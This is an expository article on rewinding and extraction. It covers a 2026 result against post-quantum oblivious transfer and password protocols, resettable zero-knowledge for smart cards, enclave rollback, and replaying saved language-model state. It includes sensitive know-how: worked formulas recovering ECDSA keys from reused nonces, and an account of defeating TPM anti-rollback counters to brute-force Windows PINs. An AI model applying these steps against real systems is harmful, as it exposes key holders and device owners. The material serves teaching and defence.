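In September 2026, Bartusek and Januzelli published an impossibility result for protocols whose extractors rely on the order of two hash queries. The result covers leading candidates for post-quantum oblivious transfer and post-quantum password login.

### What the protocols are for

In oblivious transfer, a sender has two messages and a receiver chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. Cryptographers use oblivious transfer to build protocols in which several parties compute something from their combined data without showing the data to each other.

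In 2019, Daniel Masny and Peter Rindal built a two-message oblivious transfer from a hash function and almost any key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). With a KEM, anyone with a public key can create a random key together with a ciphertext, and only the holder of the secret key can recover the random key from the ciphertext. Since the protocol works with ML-KEM, the KEM that NIST standardised in 2024, it looked ready to protect against quantum attackers.

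Password-authenticated key exchange lets two parties who share only a password agree on a strong key. An attacker can try one password per conversation, but can't record a conversation and test a whole dictionary against it later. Password managers, encrypted backups and Wi-Fi logins use such protocols. In encrypted key exchange, which Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt introduced in 1992, one party encrypts a fresh public key under the password and sends it. The other party decrypts it with the password and uses the public key to send back a key.

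Vos, Jarecki and Wood (2026) propose OQUAKE, a protocol of this family, in *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, an Internet-Draft submitted for possible standardisation. They point out that someone who records a login today and breaks its cryptography later may recover the password, and can then impersonate the user until the password changes. Their design runs OQUAKE after CPace, an older protocol based on elliptic curves, so that an attacker would have to break both to recover the password.

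In *A Hybrid Asymmetric Password-Authenticated Key Exchange in the Random Oracle Model*, Vos, Jarecki and colleagues (2025) prove security with a classical random oracle. They conjectured that the quantum case could be proved with the compressed oracle from Zhandry's *How to Record Quantum Queries, and Applications to Quantum Indifferentiability*, because their simulated oracles "only rely on historical queries in simple ways".

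### Two definitions of security

A game-based definition limits the probability that an attacker achieves a specific goal, such as recovering both of the sender's messages. A simulation-based definition compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party carries out the task. In ideal oblivious transfer, the receiver tells the trusted party its choice and gets the corresponding message. The real protocol is secure if a simulator with access only to the ideal version can produce a run that nobody can distinguish from a real one.

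In oblivious transfer, the simulator must extract the attacker's choice from the attacker's first message so that it can request the chosen message from the trusted party. In a password protocol, it must extract the password the attacker is trying, because the trusted party allows one guess per session.

Both protocols had proofs of universal composability (UC), a strong simulation-based definition of security that Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. Designers can use a UC-secure protocol inside any larger protocol as if it were a trusted party.

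### A bit hidden in the order of two queries

Bartusek and Januzelli explain their argument with a small commitment scheme taken from Masny and Rindal's protocol. The scheme uses a random oracle H and a generator G. G stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, and no two seeds give the same string. To commit to a bit b, the committer produces two strings, t₀ and t₁.

1. It picks a random string for the bit it is *not* committing to. For b = 0, that is t₁.
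2. It picks a seed s and computes the other string, here t₀ = G(s) ⊕ H(t₁), where ⊕ adds bit by bit without carrying.
3. It sends t₀ and t₁. To open the commitment later, it reveals b and s, and the receiver checks the equation.

For example, let t₁ = 1010, H(1010) = 0111 and G(s) = 0110. Then t₀ = 0110 ⊕ 0111 = 0001. To open the same commitment as 1, the committer would need a seed that G stretches to t₁ ⊕ H(t₀). If H(0001) = 0100, that string is 1010 ⊕ 0100 = 1110. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, only one string in 2^128 is an output of G, so such a seed almost certainly doesn't exist.

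An ordinary committer has to query H(t₁) before it can compute t₀. By the time it can query H(t₀), both strings are fixed, so it cannot control t₁ ⊕ H(t₀). The extractor answers the hash queries, so it sees their order without needing a snapshot or a second run. The bit is 0 if t₁ was queried first and 1 if t₀ was.

A quantum committer can run these steps on an even superposition of b = 0 and b = 1. With a single query, it then requests H(t₁) in one part of the state and H(t₀) in the other. It measures and sends t₀ and t₁ but leaves b unmeasured. Over many runs, it opens 0 and 1 equally often. The extractor has no definite order to read, and finding out which string the committer queried would amount to measuring b.

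### Why measuring the bit almost works

The extractor could measure b. It may do anything to the committer's state, provided that afterwards the committer has almost no chance of opening the other bit and no efficient distinguisher can detect a change. The distinguisher may hold quantum data entangled with the committer's.

For the committer described so far, measuring b meets both conditions. If only one opening exists, measuring b changes nothing. If both exist, with seeds s₀ and s₁, the measurement destroys the superposition of |0, s₀⟩ and |1, s₁⟩. But an algorithm that detected this could also be used to find one seed from the other, and nobody can efficiently find both seeds.

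Bartusek and Januzelli therefore changed the attack so that the distinguisher can sometimes check the superposition. Before the protocol starts, the distinguisher secretly tosses a coin.

- On heads, it prepares the superposition for the committer, but keeps the seeds and hands over only the stretched strings G(s).
- On tails, it hands over a superposition of completely random strings instead, and keeps matching copies. Bartusek and Januzelli call this the dummy branch.

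In both cases, the committer computes t₀ and t₁ and sends them. Since the outputs of G look random, neither the committer nor the extractor can tell which way the coin fell.

On tails, the distinguisher can work out exactly what state should be left. In the example, looking up H(t₀) and H(t₁) gives the string 0110 for bit 0 and 1110 for bit 1. Apart from the other registers, which the distinguisher also knows how to describe, the state should be

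(|0⟩|0110⟩ + |1⟩|1110⟩)/√2.

On tails, the distinguisher measures whether the state is untouched. An untouched state always passes, while a state whose bit someone has read passes half the time. On heads, the distinguisher measures the bit, opens the commitment with its seed and compares the bit with the extractor's answer.

Suppose an extractor almost always passed both tests. On tails, it would leave the state almost exactly as it should be. A state known this precisely can't be correlated with anything the extractor has recorded, so measuring its bit gives a fresh random result. The extractor can't distinguish heads from tails, so its answer on heads must also be wrong about half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

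The table shows how different extractors do against these tests.

| Extractor | Passes on tails | Passes on heads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bit | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Leaves the state alone and guesses | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Best partial measurement | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the last row, the extractor entangles a qubit of its own with the bit, so that the qubit's two possible states have inner product 0.71. Each test then succeeds with probability (1 + 0.71)/2. The real committer passes almost every time, so the distinguisher can detect any of these extractors.

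The theorem allows the extractor to read the committer's program, run it forwards and backwards, and answer its hash queries in any way. The extractor lacks access only to the distinguisher's own register. This restriction is reasonable for composable security, because an attacker in a larger protocol may share entangled data with a party that the extractor doesn't control.

Online extraction works for ordinary hash commitments because a published hash almost always fixes the committed string. Here, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so reading it must noticeably disturb the quantum state.

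### From the commitment to the protocols

In Masny and Rindal's protocol, the receiver commits to its choice in the same way, with a KEM public key in place of G(s). The sender computes t₀ ⊕ H(t₁) and t₁ ⊕ H(t₀), treats each as a public key, and sends a ciphertext for each. The receiver has the secret key for only one.

The attack works for every KEM with reliable decryption. If the KEM's public keys look random, the argument about the commitment applies. If they don't, a dishonest sender can tell which of the two strings is a real public key and thereby learn the receiver's choice, so the protocol was already insecure.

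To attack encrypted key exchange, an adversary encrypts a public key under a superposition of two passwords, such as 1234 and 9876. A simulator would have to extract one password from this message without disturbing the superposition. The attack works on any variant in which someone who knows the password can recover the public key and any other random choices used to make the message. All known variants have this property, including Tempo, which resists timing attacks, and OQUAKE, so the conjecture about OQUAKE is false.

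The draft's combined protocol is also affected. A quantum computer can break the assumption behind CPace, so the argument for security against quantum attackers depends on OQUAKE, whose UC proof doesn't carry over to those attackers.

Other password protocols avoid the problem. *Hybrid Password Authentication Key Exchange in the UC Framework* (Lyu and Liu, 2024) describes ways to combine two password protocols, and some of the combined protocols are UC-secure in the quantum random oracle model. Bartusek and Januzelli leave open whether any practically efficient method can turn a KEM into a two-message oblivious transfer or a password protocol with simulation-based security in that model.

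### What the attacker still cannot do

The attack doesn't reveal anyone's password or give a receiver both messages. An attacker that sends a superposition of the passwords 1234 and 9876 has still made only one guess. It may not know which password it tried until it measures its state, but it can't get the session keys for both.

Bartusek and Januzelli proved this kind of security for three constructions.

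- The small commitment scheme is collapse-binding, the standard form of binding against quantum attackers.
- In Masny and Rindal's protocol, suppose someone picks one of the two keys at random after the sender has replied and asks a dishonest receiver for it. The receiver succeeds with probability at most 1/2, plus a negligible amount.
- In once-encrypted key exchange, where only the first message is encrypted under the password, an attacker facing a random four-digit PIN can distinguish the other party's key from random data with an advantage of at most 1/10,000, plus a negligible amount.

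Because each key has only one correct value, the proof for oblivious transfer can rewind the receiver as Unruh's extractor does. A receiver that produces a randomly chosen key with probability 1/2 + ε would then produce both keys with probability at least ε². For example, a receiver that succeeds 70 percent of the time would produce both keys at least 4 percent of the time. Measure-and-reprogram then turns a receiver that finds both keys into an attack on the KEM.

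The password proof must also show that an attacker who cannot name the key cannot distinguish it from random data. Earlier lemmas for this weaken the bound by a factor that grows with the number of hash queries, so a starting bound of 1/10,000 could give no guarantee after about 10,000 queries. Bartusek and Januzelli prove a version that adds only a negligible amount to the bound, though their proof uses a slower (but still efficient) algorithm. AI tools found the central idea of this version.

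The password theorem covers only a single session in isolation, not an attacker who sits between two honest parties or runs many sessions at once. It applies only to the version that encrypts the public key with two rounds of hashing, and it requires the responding party to add a random salt when deriving the session key. For versions that instead use an ideal cipher (a random permutation for each password), game-based security against quantum attackers remains an open question.

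The numerical guarantees are also weak. If an attacker makes q hash queries, turning two keys into an attack on the KEM loses a factor of (2q + 1)⁴ for oblivious transfer and (2q + 1)⁸ for the password protocol. For 2^60 queries, these factors are about 2^244 and 2^488. The proofs rule out efficient attacks in principle, but they give little assurance about ML-KEM at its actual key sizes.

The two protocols have no general guarantee of security when used as building blocks in larger protocols. Suppose a larger protocol uses oblivious transfer to feed one party's private input into a joint computation. Its security proof would normally extract that input and pass it to the trusted party for the whole computation. If extraction fails, the proof cannot continue, and the designer has to find another argument for that protocol. Bartusek and Januzelli know of no larger protocol in which this leads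 to an obvious attack, and they list finding one as an open problem.

### Are the counterexamples still artificial?

Many cryptographers expected a natural protocol with a classical random-oracle proof to stay secure in the quantum model if its other assumptions hold against quantum computers. The known exceptions, some of them from Yamakawa and Zhandry's *Classical vs Quantum Random Oracles*, were built to fail in the quantum model, for example around a test that only someone with quantum access to the oracle can pass. Bartusek and Januzelli quote a 2024 report from the European standards organisation ETSI that calls these examples "completely artificial".

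That description doesn't fit Masny and Rindal's protocol or OQUAKE, which their designers intended for practical use. The attack also needs only a random oracle and public keys that look random, not special black boxes like those in the 2014 separations. So the expectation was wrong for simulation-based security, and a missing quantum proof there can no longer be attributed to a lack of proof techniques.

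For game-based security, the new examples on balance support the old expectation. Oblivious transfer and the hashed version of the password protocol keep the guarantees described above under essentially the same assumptions about the KEM as in the classical proofs. So whether a designer can rely on the expectation depends on which security definition the application needs. Designers of password protocols usually aim for UC security because people reuse passwords and choose related ones.

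## Smart cards and other provers that a verifier can reset

A real verifier can rewind some devices, although cryptographers assume it can't when they let an extractor rewind the prover. An ordinary smart card draws its power from the card reader, so a dishonest reader can cut the power in the middle of a proof and restart the card. If the card then reuses the same random numbers, the reader can run the extractor on it and get its key.

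### Two questions to one card

*Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the attack with a proof about square roots. The card's secret is x, and the public key is x² modulo a number n that nobody can factor. The card picks a random r and sends r². The verifier replies with a bit, and the card answers with r if the bit is 0 and x·r if it is 1.

Suppose n = 77 and x = 10, so the public key is 100 − 77 = 23. If the card picks r = 3, it sends 9, and its two possible answers are 3 and 30. Neither answer reveals x on its own. A reader that asks for the first, cuts the power and asks for the second can recover x by dividing 30 by 3 to get 10.

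Even a card reader that chooses its questions honestly can learn the secret. Suppose a login consists of 40 such exchanges and the card uses the same 40 random numbers in the next login. The reader's questions in each login form a random series of 40 bits. Two such series almost certainly differ somewhere, and one difference reveals the secret. The three-colouring proof takes more runs to break. A restarted prover commits to the same colouring each time, so a verifier that opens two neighbouring points per run learns the whole colouring after a number of runs proportional to the number of points.

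Canetti and colleagues note that a card could resist resets if it had a built-in power supply, or tamper-proof rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. Ordinary cards had neither. The operator of a virtual machine can also reset it at any time by restoring a saved copy.

### Random numbers used twice

A signer that uses the same random number for two signatures has the same problem without any reset. In the widely used signature scheme ECDSA, the signer has a secret key d and picks a random number k for each signature. The signature consists of a number R, which depends only on k, and

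S = (e + d·R)/k,

where e is the hash of the message. Two signatures with the same k also have the same R, and anyone can solve the two equations:

k = (e₁ − e₂)/(S₁ − S₂) and d = (k·S₁ − e₁)/R.

For an example modulo 11, let d = 7, k = 3 and R = 5. Messages with the hashes 2 and 4 then get the signatures S₁ = 5 and S₂ = 2. The first formula gives k = −2/3 = 3, and the second gives d = (15 − 2)/5 = 7. This is essentially the extractor's calculation for Schnorr's proof, with R as the commitment and the two hashes as challenges. But here the attacker can use two published signatures without interacting with the signer, and the repeated R shows which two to use.

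Sony lost the signing key for PlayStation 3 software this way. In *Console Hacking 2010*, presented at the Chaos Communication Congress on 29 December 2010, the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues explained that these equations applied to Sony's signatures. With the key, anyone could sign programs that the console would accept as Sony's. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) reported that Sony had apparently not bothered to generate random numbers, though the group had not yet offered proof that it had the key. Later work treats the key as compromised.

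The mistake has recurred on a larger scale. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA* (2023), a set of slides by the French security agency ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, reports that about 26 percent of roughly 313,000 ECDSA certificates collected from Cisco firewalls had duplicate random numbers. Once an attacker has one firewall's key, the equation for S gives every k that the firewall has used. If another firewall used one of those numbers, the attacker can compute its key too.

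A signer can avoid the problem by computing k from the message and a secret value with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret. Signing the same message twice then produces the same signature, so an attacker learns nothing new, and a different message gets a different k. Ed25519, another common signature scheme, works this way. A smart card in a live proof can't do quite the same thing, because it has to send its commitment before it learns the challenge.

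### Making the verifier commit first

Canetti and colleagues solved this by making the verifier fix its challenge before the card sends anything. They first defined the goal, which they called resettable zero-knowledge. A proof has this property if the verifier learns only that the statement is true, even in the following situation.

1. The prover draws its random numbers once and keeps them.
2. The verifier runs the protocol with the prover any polynomial number of times. The prover starts each run from the same state, but the verifier can use what it learned in earlier runs.
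3. A simulator that never meets the prover must produce an output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the verifier's.

A power cut only returns the card to the beginning of a conversation, but the verifier can then repeat its earlier messages, get the same replies, and change the next message. The definition therefore covers rewinding to any point in a conversation. Running several conversations at once gives the verifier no additional power. None of the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time met the definition.

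The defence starts from Goldreich and Kahan's protocol, in which the verifier first commits to its challenges. The card applies a pseudorandom function to this commitment to generate its random numbers for the rest of the run. If the verifier sends the same commitment after a reset, the card repeats its random numbers. The verifier can open that commitment only to the same challenges, so it sees the same conversation again. If it sends a different commitment, the card uses new random numbers, and the earlier run doesn't help the verifier.

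Because the verifier can still refuse to open its commitment, Canetti and colleagues could prove only a weaker property for this protocol, called witness indistinguishability. It means that the verifier can't tell which witness the prover is using when a statement has several. They achieved full resettable zero-knowledge for every problem in NP with a longer protocol, whose number of messages grows with the security level. A constant number of messages is enough if every verifier has registered a public key beforehand. That would suit smart cards, since the few companies that accept the cards would register keys rather than the many cardholders.

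### Why the extractor needs the program

Protection against resets conflicts with the usual definition of a proof of knowledge. Suppose a card's protocol is resettable zero-knowledge and also has a black-box extractor, which can run and rewind the prover but not read its program. A dishonest verifier can then run the extractor on the card, resetting it wherever the extractor would rewind, and obtain the witness. Resettable zero-knowledge means that a simulator can produce the same kind of output without the card. Anyone could therefore compute the witness from the public statement, and the proof would be pointless.

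This rules out all login schemes in which a card proves that it knows a secret, if an attacker can reset the card. Canetti and colleagues suggested that the card should instead prove only the truth of a statement that nobody without the secret could prove. Bellare and colleagues (2001) studied login protocols directly. Their attacker can talk to several copies of the prover at once and reset each of them, and then tries to impersonate the prover.

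In *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) kept proofs of knowledge possible for resettable provers by giving the extractor the prover's program. A verifier with a card reader can't use the same method, because it can reset the card but can't read the program and keys inside.

Barak and colleagues also had to change the protocol, since an extractor can't ask two different questions if it has committed to one. The verifier still commits to its challenges at the start, but it later announces them without opening the commitment and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they are the ones it committed to. The extractor can announce different challenges and fake this proof by running the proof's simulator, which uses the card's program. A real verifier can't fake the proof, as long as it remains sound when the card, which checks it, is reset.

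### Provers that reset the verifier

The inner proof must therefore withstand the opposite attack, in which a prover resets the verifier. Barak and colleagues call a protocol resettably sound if such a prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement.

Most sigma-protocols fail this test if the verifier draws its random numbers only once. In the Schnorr example, a cheating prover that can restart the verifier with the same random numbers can learn the challenge before choosing its commitment. It sends any commitment, sees that the challenge is 2, restarts the verifier and sends a commitment prepared for 2.

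The remedy is again to derive randomness from the messages received. The verifier computes each challenge by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the conversation so far, so a new commitment gets a new challenge. This resembles the Fiat–Shamir construction, but the function is secret and the proof needs no random oracle.

The cheat can still try many commitments and keep the best result. If it sends m messages in total and convinces the verifier with probability ε, Barak and colleagues show that a cheat without resets would succeed with probability at least about ε/m^c, where c is the number of challenges in the protocol. Suppose a protocol has one challenge and a cheat without resets succeeds with probability 2^−80. A cheat that can reset the verifier and sends a million messages then succeeds with probability at most about 2^−60. With five challenges, the same calculation gives no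 guarantee, which is why the theorem covers only protocols with a constant number of rounds.

Adding zero-knowledge is difficult because a black-box simulator convinces the verifier by rewinding it, and a resetting prover can do the same. A protocol with such a simulator could therefore be secure only for problems that an ordinary computer can solve without a proof. Boaz Barak had just constructed a constant-round argument whose simulator reads the verifier's program. Applying the pseudorandom function to this argument gives resettably-sound zero-knowledge for all of NP, if collision-resistant hash functions exist. The result holds only against efficient provers, because a prover with unlimited computing power could run enough sessions to predict almost everything the verifier would do with its fixed supply of random numbers.

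Barak and colleagues left open whether one protocol could withstand resets of both parties. Deng, Goyal and Sahai constructed such a protocol in 2009, according to *Resettably-Sound Resettable Zero Knowledge in Constant Rounds* (Chongchitmate, Ostrovsky and Visconti, 2017). *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, by Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, presents a protocol that assumes only that one-way functions exist, but it still needs many rounds. The 2017 paper's protocol needs a constant number of rounds.

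### Resets in superposition

A quantum prover can easily reset an ordinary verifier, since the verifier's state is classical data. Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli (2021), in *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge*, also let the prover send a superposition of many partial conversations and get back a superposition of the verifier's next messages, all computed with the same fixed random numbers. A smart card with ordinary electrical contacts would not answer such a query. Bitansky and colleagues accept that a definition with only classical resets can be meaningful where someone can enforce that limit. They chose the stronger definition partly because it describes exactly what a black-box quantum simulator can do.

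It follows that a resettably-sound protocol can have a black-box quantum simulator only for problems that quantum computers can solve. Bitansky and colleagues then prove that deriving the challenges from the messages makes three-message protocols resettably sound against quantum provers, along with constant-round protocols in which the verifier sends only random challenges. Their proof uses the measure-and-reprogram method developed for Fiat–Shamir. Neither kind of protocol can therefore be black-box zero-knowledge for all of NP, under the same condition as in Chia, Chung and colleagues' theorem.

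The condition on the number of rounds is tight. Watrous's simulator works if one runs Blum's protocol a logarithmic number of times in parallel and repeats this in sequence. The number of sequential repetitions can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The simulator for a protocol that is both resettably sound and zero-knowledge has to use the verifier's program. In slightly simplified form, Bitansky and colleagues' construction gives the simulator a trapdoor.

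1. The verifier picks two secret strings, u and v. It sends an encryption of u and a scrambled program that accepts only encryptions of v.
2. The prover sends a string in hidden form. If the string is u, the verifier returns v, also in hidden form.
3. The prover shows that either the original statement is true or there is a ciphertext that the scrambled program accepts, without showing which.

An honest prover doesn't know u, so it sends any string in step 2 and uses its real witness in step 3. A cheating prover can't find u either, however often it resets the verifier. But the simulator has the verifier's program and can run it on encrypted data. Since u is available inside the encryption, the simulator feeds it to the verifier and gets back an encryption of v, which the scrambled program accepts. That program then also returns the decryption key, which the simulator needs to recover the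 verifier's quantum state and continue.

The construction assumes that Learning with Errors is hard, and it needs the same kind of encryption as Bitansky and Shmueli's constant-round argument. That argument was not resettably sound, because a prover could run the verifier until it opened its challenge, then reset the verifier and prepare a proof to match that challenge.

The difference between having a program and only being able to question it also leads to a result about obfuscation. Consider a function that takes the conversation so far and returns the verifier's next message, or a secret password if the conversation is complete and convincing.

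Someone who can only query this function is like a resetting prover. To get the password, they would have to convince the verifier without a witness. Resettable soundness rules this out because nobody can efficiently distinguish the statement in the function from a false one. But someone with any working program for the function can run the simulator on it, obtain a convincing conversation and read the password. Scrambling the program can't prevent this, even if the scrambled program is a quantum state.

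So no obfuscator can guarantee for every function that the obfuscated program reveals only what one could learn by querying it. Two groups had recently proved this for quantum obfuscation by other methods. In the classical setting, Bitansky and Paneth had used the connection in the other direction to build resettably-sound protocols from the impossibility of obfuscation. These results don't apply to indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind used in Shmueli and Zhandry's hash function.

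### Counters that only go up

Deriving randomness from messages protects a device after a reset, while hardware designers try to prevent the reset itself. Many processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. An enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so it encrypts its state with a key specific to the device and stores it on the ordinary disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that the restarted enclave can check that it wrote the stored state, but not that this is the latest version, so an attacker who has kept an old copy can put it back.

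The usual countermeasure is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can increase but never decrease. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how an enclave increases the counter before saving its state, then stores the new value with the state as a version number. If the saved state has version 41 and the counter is at 42, the enclave stops.

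Such counters have several limits.

- **Availability.** *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) finds that commercial enclaves rarely offer them, and *Chimera* (2026) still lists restored states among the open weaknesses of enclaves. Intel's SGX enclaves had counters, but Matetic (2017), in *ROTE*, criticised their limited security and poor performance. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support article last reviewed in 2021, newer SGX development kits for Linux lack the counter functions. Intel adds that some users turn to the trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component, for counters.
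- **Moving to another machine.** A cloud provider may move a running enclave to different hardware, but the counter stays behind unless the software transfers its value securely.
- **Cloning.** A version number doesn't stop someone from starting two copies of the latest state. If both copies hold the same random numbers, asking each a different question works as well as a reset.

Counters can also fail against an attacker with physical access to the machine. Windows accepts PINs as short as four digits because the TPM limits guessing. By default, it allows 32 wrong guesses and then one more every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 PINs would take 69 days. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first practical study of the counters that should stop an attacker from restoring an earlier version of the TPM's record of wrong guesses. On many newer PCs, the counters are in a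 memory chip outside the processor, and an attacker can interfere with the connection between the two. Werling and colleagues defeated the counters on two laptops. At the speed they measured, finding a four-digit PIN would take at most 40 hours.

This attack restores the guesses that the attacker has used up, rather than extracting two answers to one commitment. None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws by November 2026. Microsoft decided to raise its recommended minimum to six digits, which would lengthen the attack to as much as 168 days.

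Several machines working together can protect against resets better than one machine alone. In the system of Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), enclaves on different processors help one another detect old states, so an attacker must reset all of them to succeed. A single stolen smart card lacks this protection because it has no other machines to help it detect a reset.

Keshavarzi and colleagues show that, even with several machines, a restarted machine can't safely recover just by asking a group of others and adopting the newest state they report. They also found errors in some earlier recovery protocols and calculated how many machines reliable storage needs. Suppose that throughout, at most k machines fail, at most r of these return to an old state, and at most b healthy machines crash and restart. The storage then needs at least 2k + min(b, r) + 1 machines. With two failures, five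 machines are enough if neither failed machine can return to an old state. If both can, and at least two healthy machines may restart, the storage needs seven.

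## What it takes to save and re-run a language model

The operator of a language model only has to keep a copy of the text to question the model again from the same state. The model can continue from that text any number of times, with a different question each time. An attacker who wants to ask a smart card two questions from the same state has to cut its power or defeat a hardware counter.

### The parts of the state

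A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The program stores each token as a whole number. At every step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks the next token using these scores and random numbers. The state of a conversation has five parts.

1. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They stay the same throughout the conversation.
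2. The tokens so far include the developer's instructions and any reasoning that the user doesn't see.
3. The sampler's state consists of its random seed and its position in the series of random numbers that follows from the seed.
4. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one.
5. The surroundings are everything outside the model that can affect what happens next, such as files, tools, stored notes and other people.

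The first four are strings of bits in ordinary memory. Reading them doesn't change them, and the no-cloning theorem doesn't apply to them, so a program can copy them without error. A restored model has no trace of the earlier attempt, because any trace would be in the parts the program has reset. But if the surroundings give the model access to a clock, or to notes it saved during the first attempt, it may be able to detect that someone is running it again.

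### The cache and the text behind it

The cache is usually the largest part of the state that belongs to a single conversation. In a standard design, every layer of the model stores a key and a value for each token in each of its key-value heads. Keys and values are lists of numbers, and their length is the head dimension. Each token therefore adds

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

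*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives these figures for a model whose weights Meta has released, as Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. It has 52 layers, 2 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With two bytes per number, each token adds

2 × 52 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 53,248 bytes.

Each token takes up four bytes, so by this formula the cache is about 13,000 times as large as the text. For long texts the cache is smaller than the formula gives, because three in four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens and can discard older entries. At 100,000 tokens, the 39 short-range layers need 0.08 gigabytes and the other 13 need 1.33, for a total of 1.4 gigabytes instead of 5.3. The list of tokens takes up 400 kilobytes.

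A snapshot can leave out the cache, since the model can recompute it from the tokens. The weights take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, but all conversations share one copy. Saving a thousand conversations of this length therefore takes only another 400 megabytes.

Recomputing the cache for a long text takes time, so an operator who wants to branch many times from one point may prefer to save the cache as well. In the standard design, going back ten tokens means deleting the last ten entries. Newer designs make this harder. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which only 16 of the 64 layers have an ordinary cache, of 64 kibibytes per token. The other 48 layers fold each new token into a fixed-size summary, overwriting the old one. To go back, the operator needs a copy of the summary saved at that point or has to process the text again.

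### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, so the same text should continue the same way each time. Thinking Machines Lab tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

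The differences come from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

It was less clear why the order should vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once and the result depends on the order in which they execute. Thinking Machines Lab quoted this explanation and disagreed. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. The order varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch and splits up its sums according to the size of the batch. The rounding errors in one user's answer therefore depend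 on how many other requests the server is handling.

The fix is to split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. Suppose the model must add up contributions from 1,000 cached tokens. A server might normally cut them into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces when it is busier. The batch-invariant version always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical.

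The change slows generation. In one test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies, or about 62 percent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34 percent for a later version.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding errors can change a model's output. They ran four models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With the 32-bit format FP32, both figures were zero. On an easier set of problems, more than 90 percent of the model's answers diverged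 at some point with BF16, compared with 2.2 percent with FP32.

FP32 doubles the memory and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of the answers diverged.

### Restoring the cache from the text

Batch size is not the only thing that varies. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always get bit-for-bit identical logits, as long as the model and its configuration stay the same. They then tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models.

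One of their tests reproduces what happens when someone restores a conversation from its text. The program first generates a reply token by token. A second copy then processes the prompt and parts of the reply in a single pass, and the test compares the logits at each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's default mode gave identical logits in 53 of 384 comparisons, and its batch-invariant mode did so in all 384. For Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode gave identical logits in only 5 or 192 comparisons, depending on the attention software. Qin and colleagues point out that such a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, because the mode may be good enough for its intended use.

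The researchers' own program, Vosti, gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also give computer-checked proofs that every entry in its cache equals the one the model would compute from the tokens alone. With most other programs, a cache recomputed from saved text matches the original only up to rounding errors. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the default modes.

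### The same output or the same odds

Whether such errors matter depends on the purpose of the replay. *Exact* replay produces the same output, token for token. *Distributional* replay produces each possible output with the same probability as before. Someone checking what a model did in the past may need exact replay, but an extractor needs only distributional replay, as the calculation for Schnorr's proof shows.

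That calculation uses only the number of challenges and P, the prover's chance of answering a random challenge correctly. When the prover is a language model, the extractor can draw new random numbers for the sampler with each new challenge, and the extractor's success rate is at least as high as before.

This calculation doesn't require the model to repeat an output. A repeated output would be useless because the extractor already has that answer. The replay can also be slightly inaccurate. If rounding errors change the model's chance of answering each challenge by at most one percentage point, they change P by at most one percentage point.

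Yuan and colleagues' data suggest that rounding errors mostly act like a new random seed. In one of their examples, one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another run of the same model, at the same point in the text, gave them 46.64 and 46.65 percent. At temperature zero, this shift changes the chosen word from "know" to "have". If the sampler draws at random, the chance of each of these words changes by about three percentage points.

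The large variation in accuracy also looks like chance. The competition has 30 problems, and if a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each one, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, almost exactly what Yuan and colleagues found.

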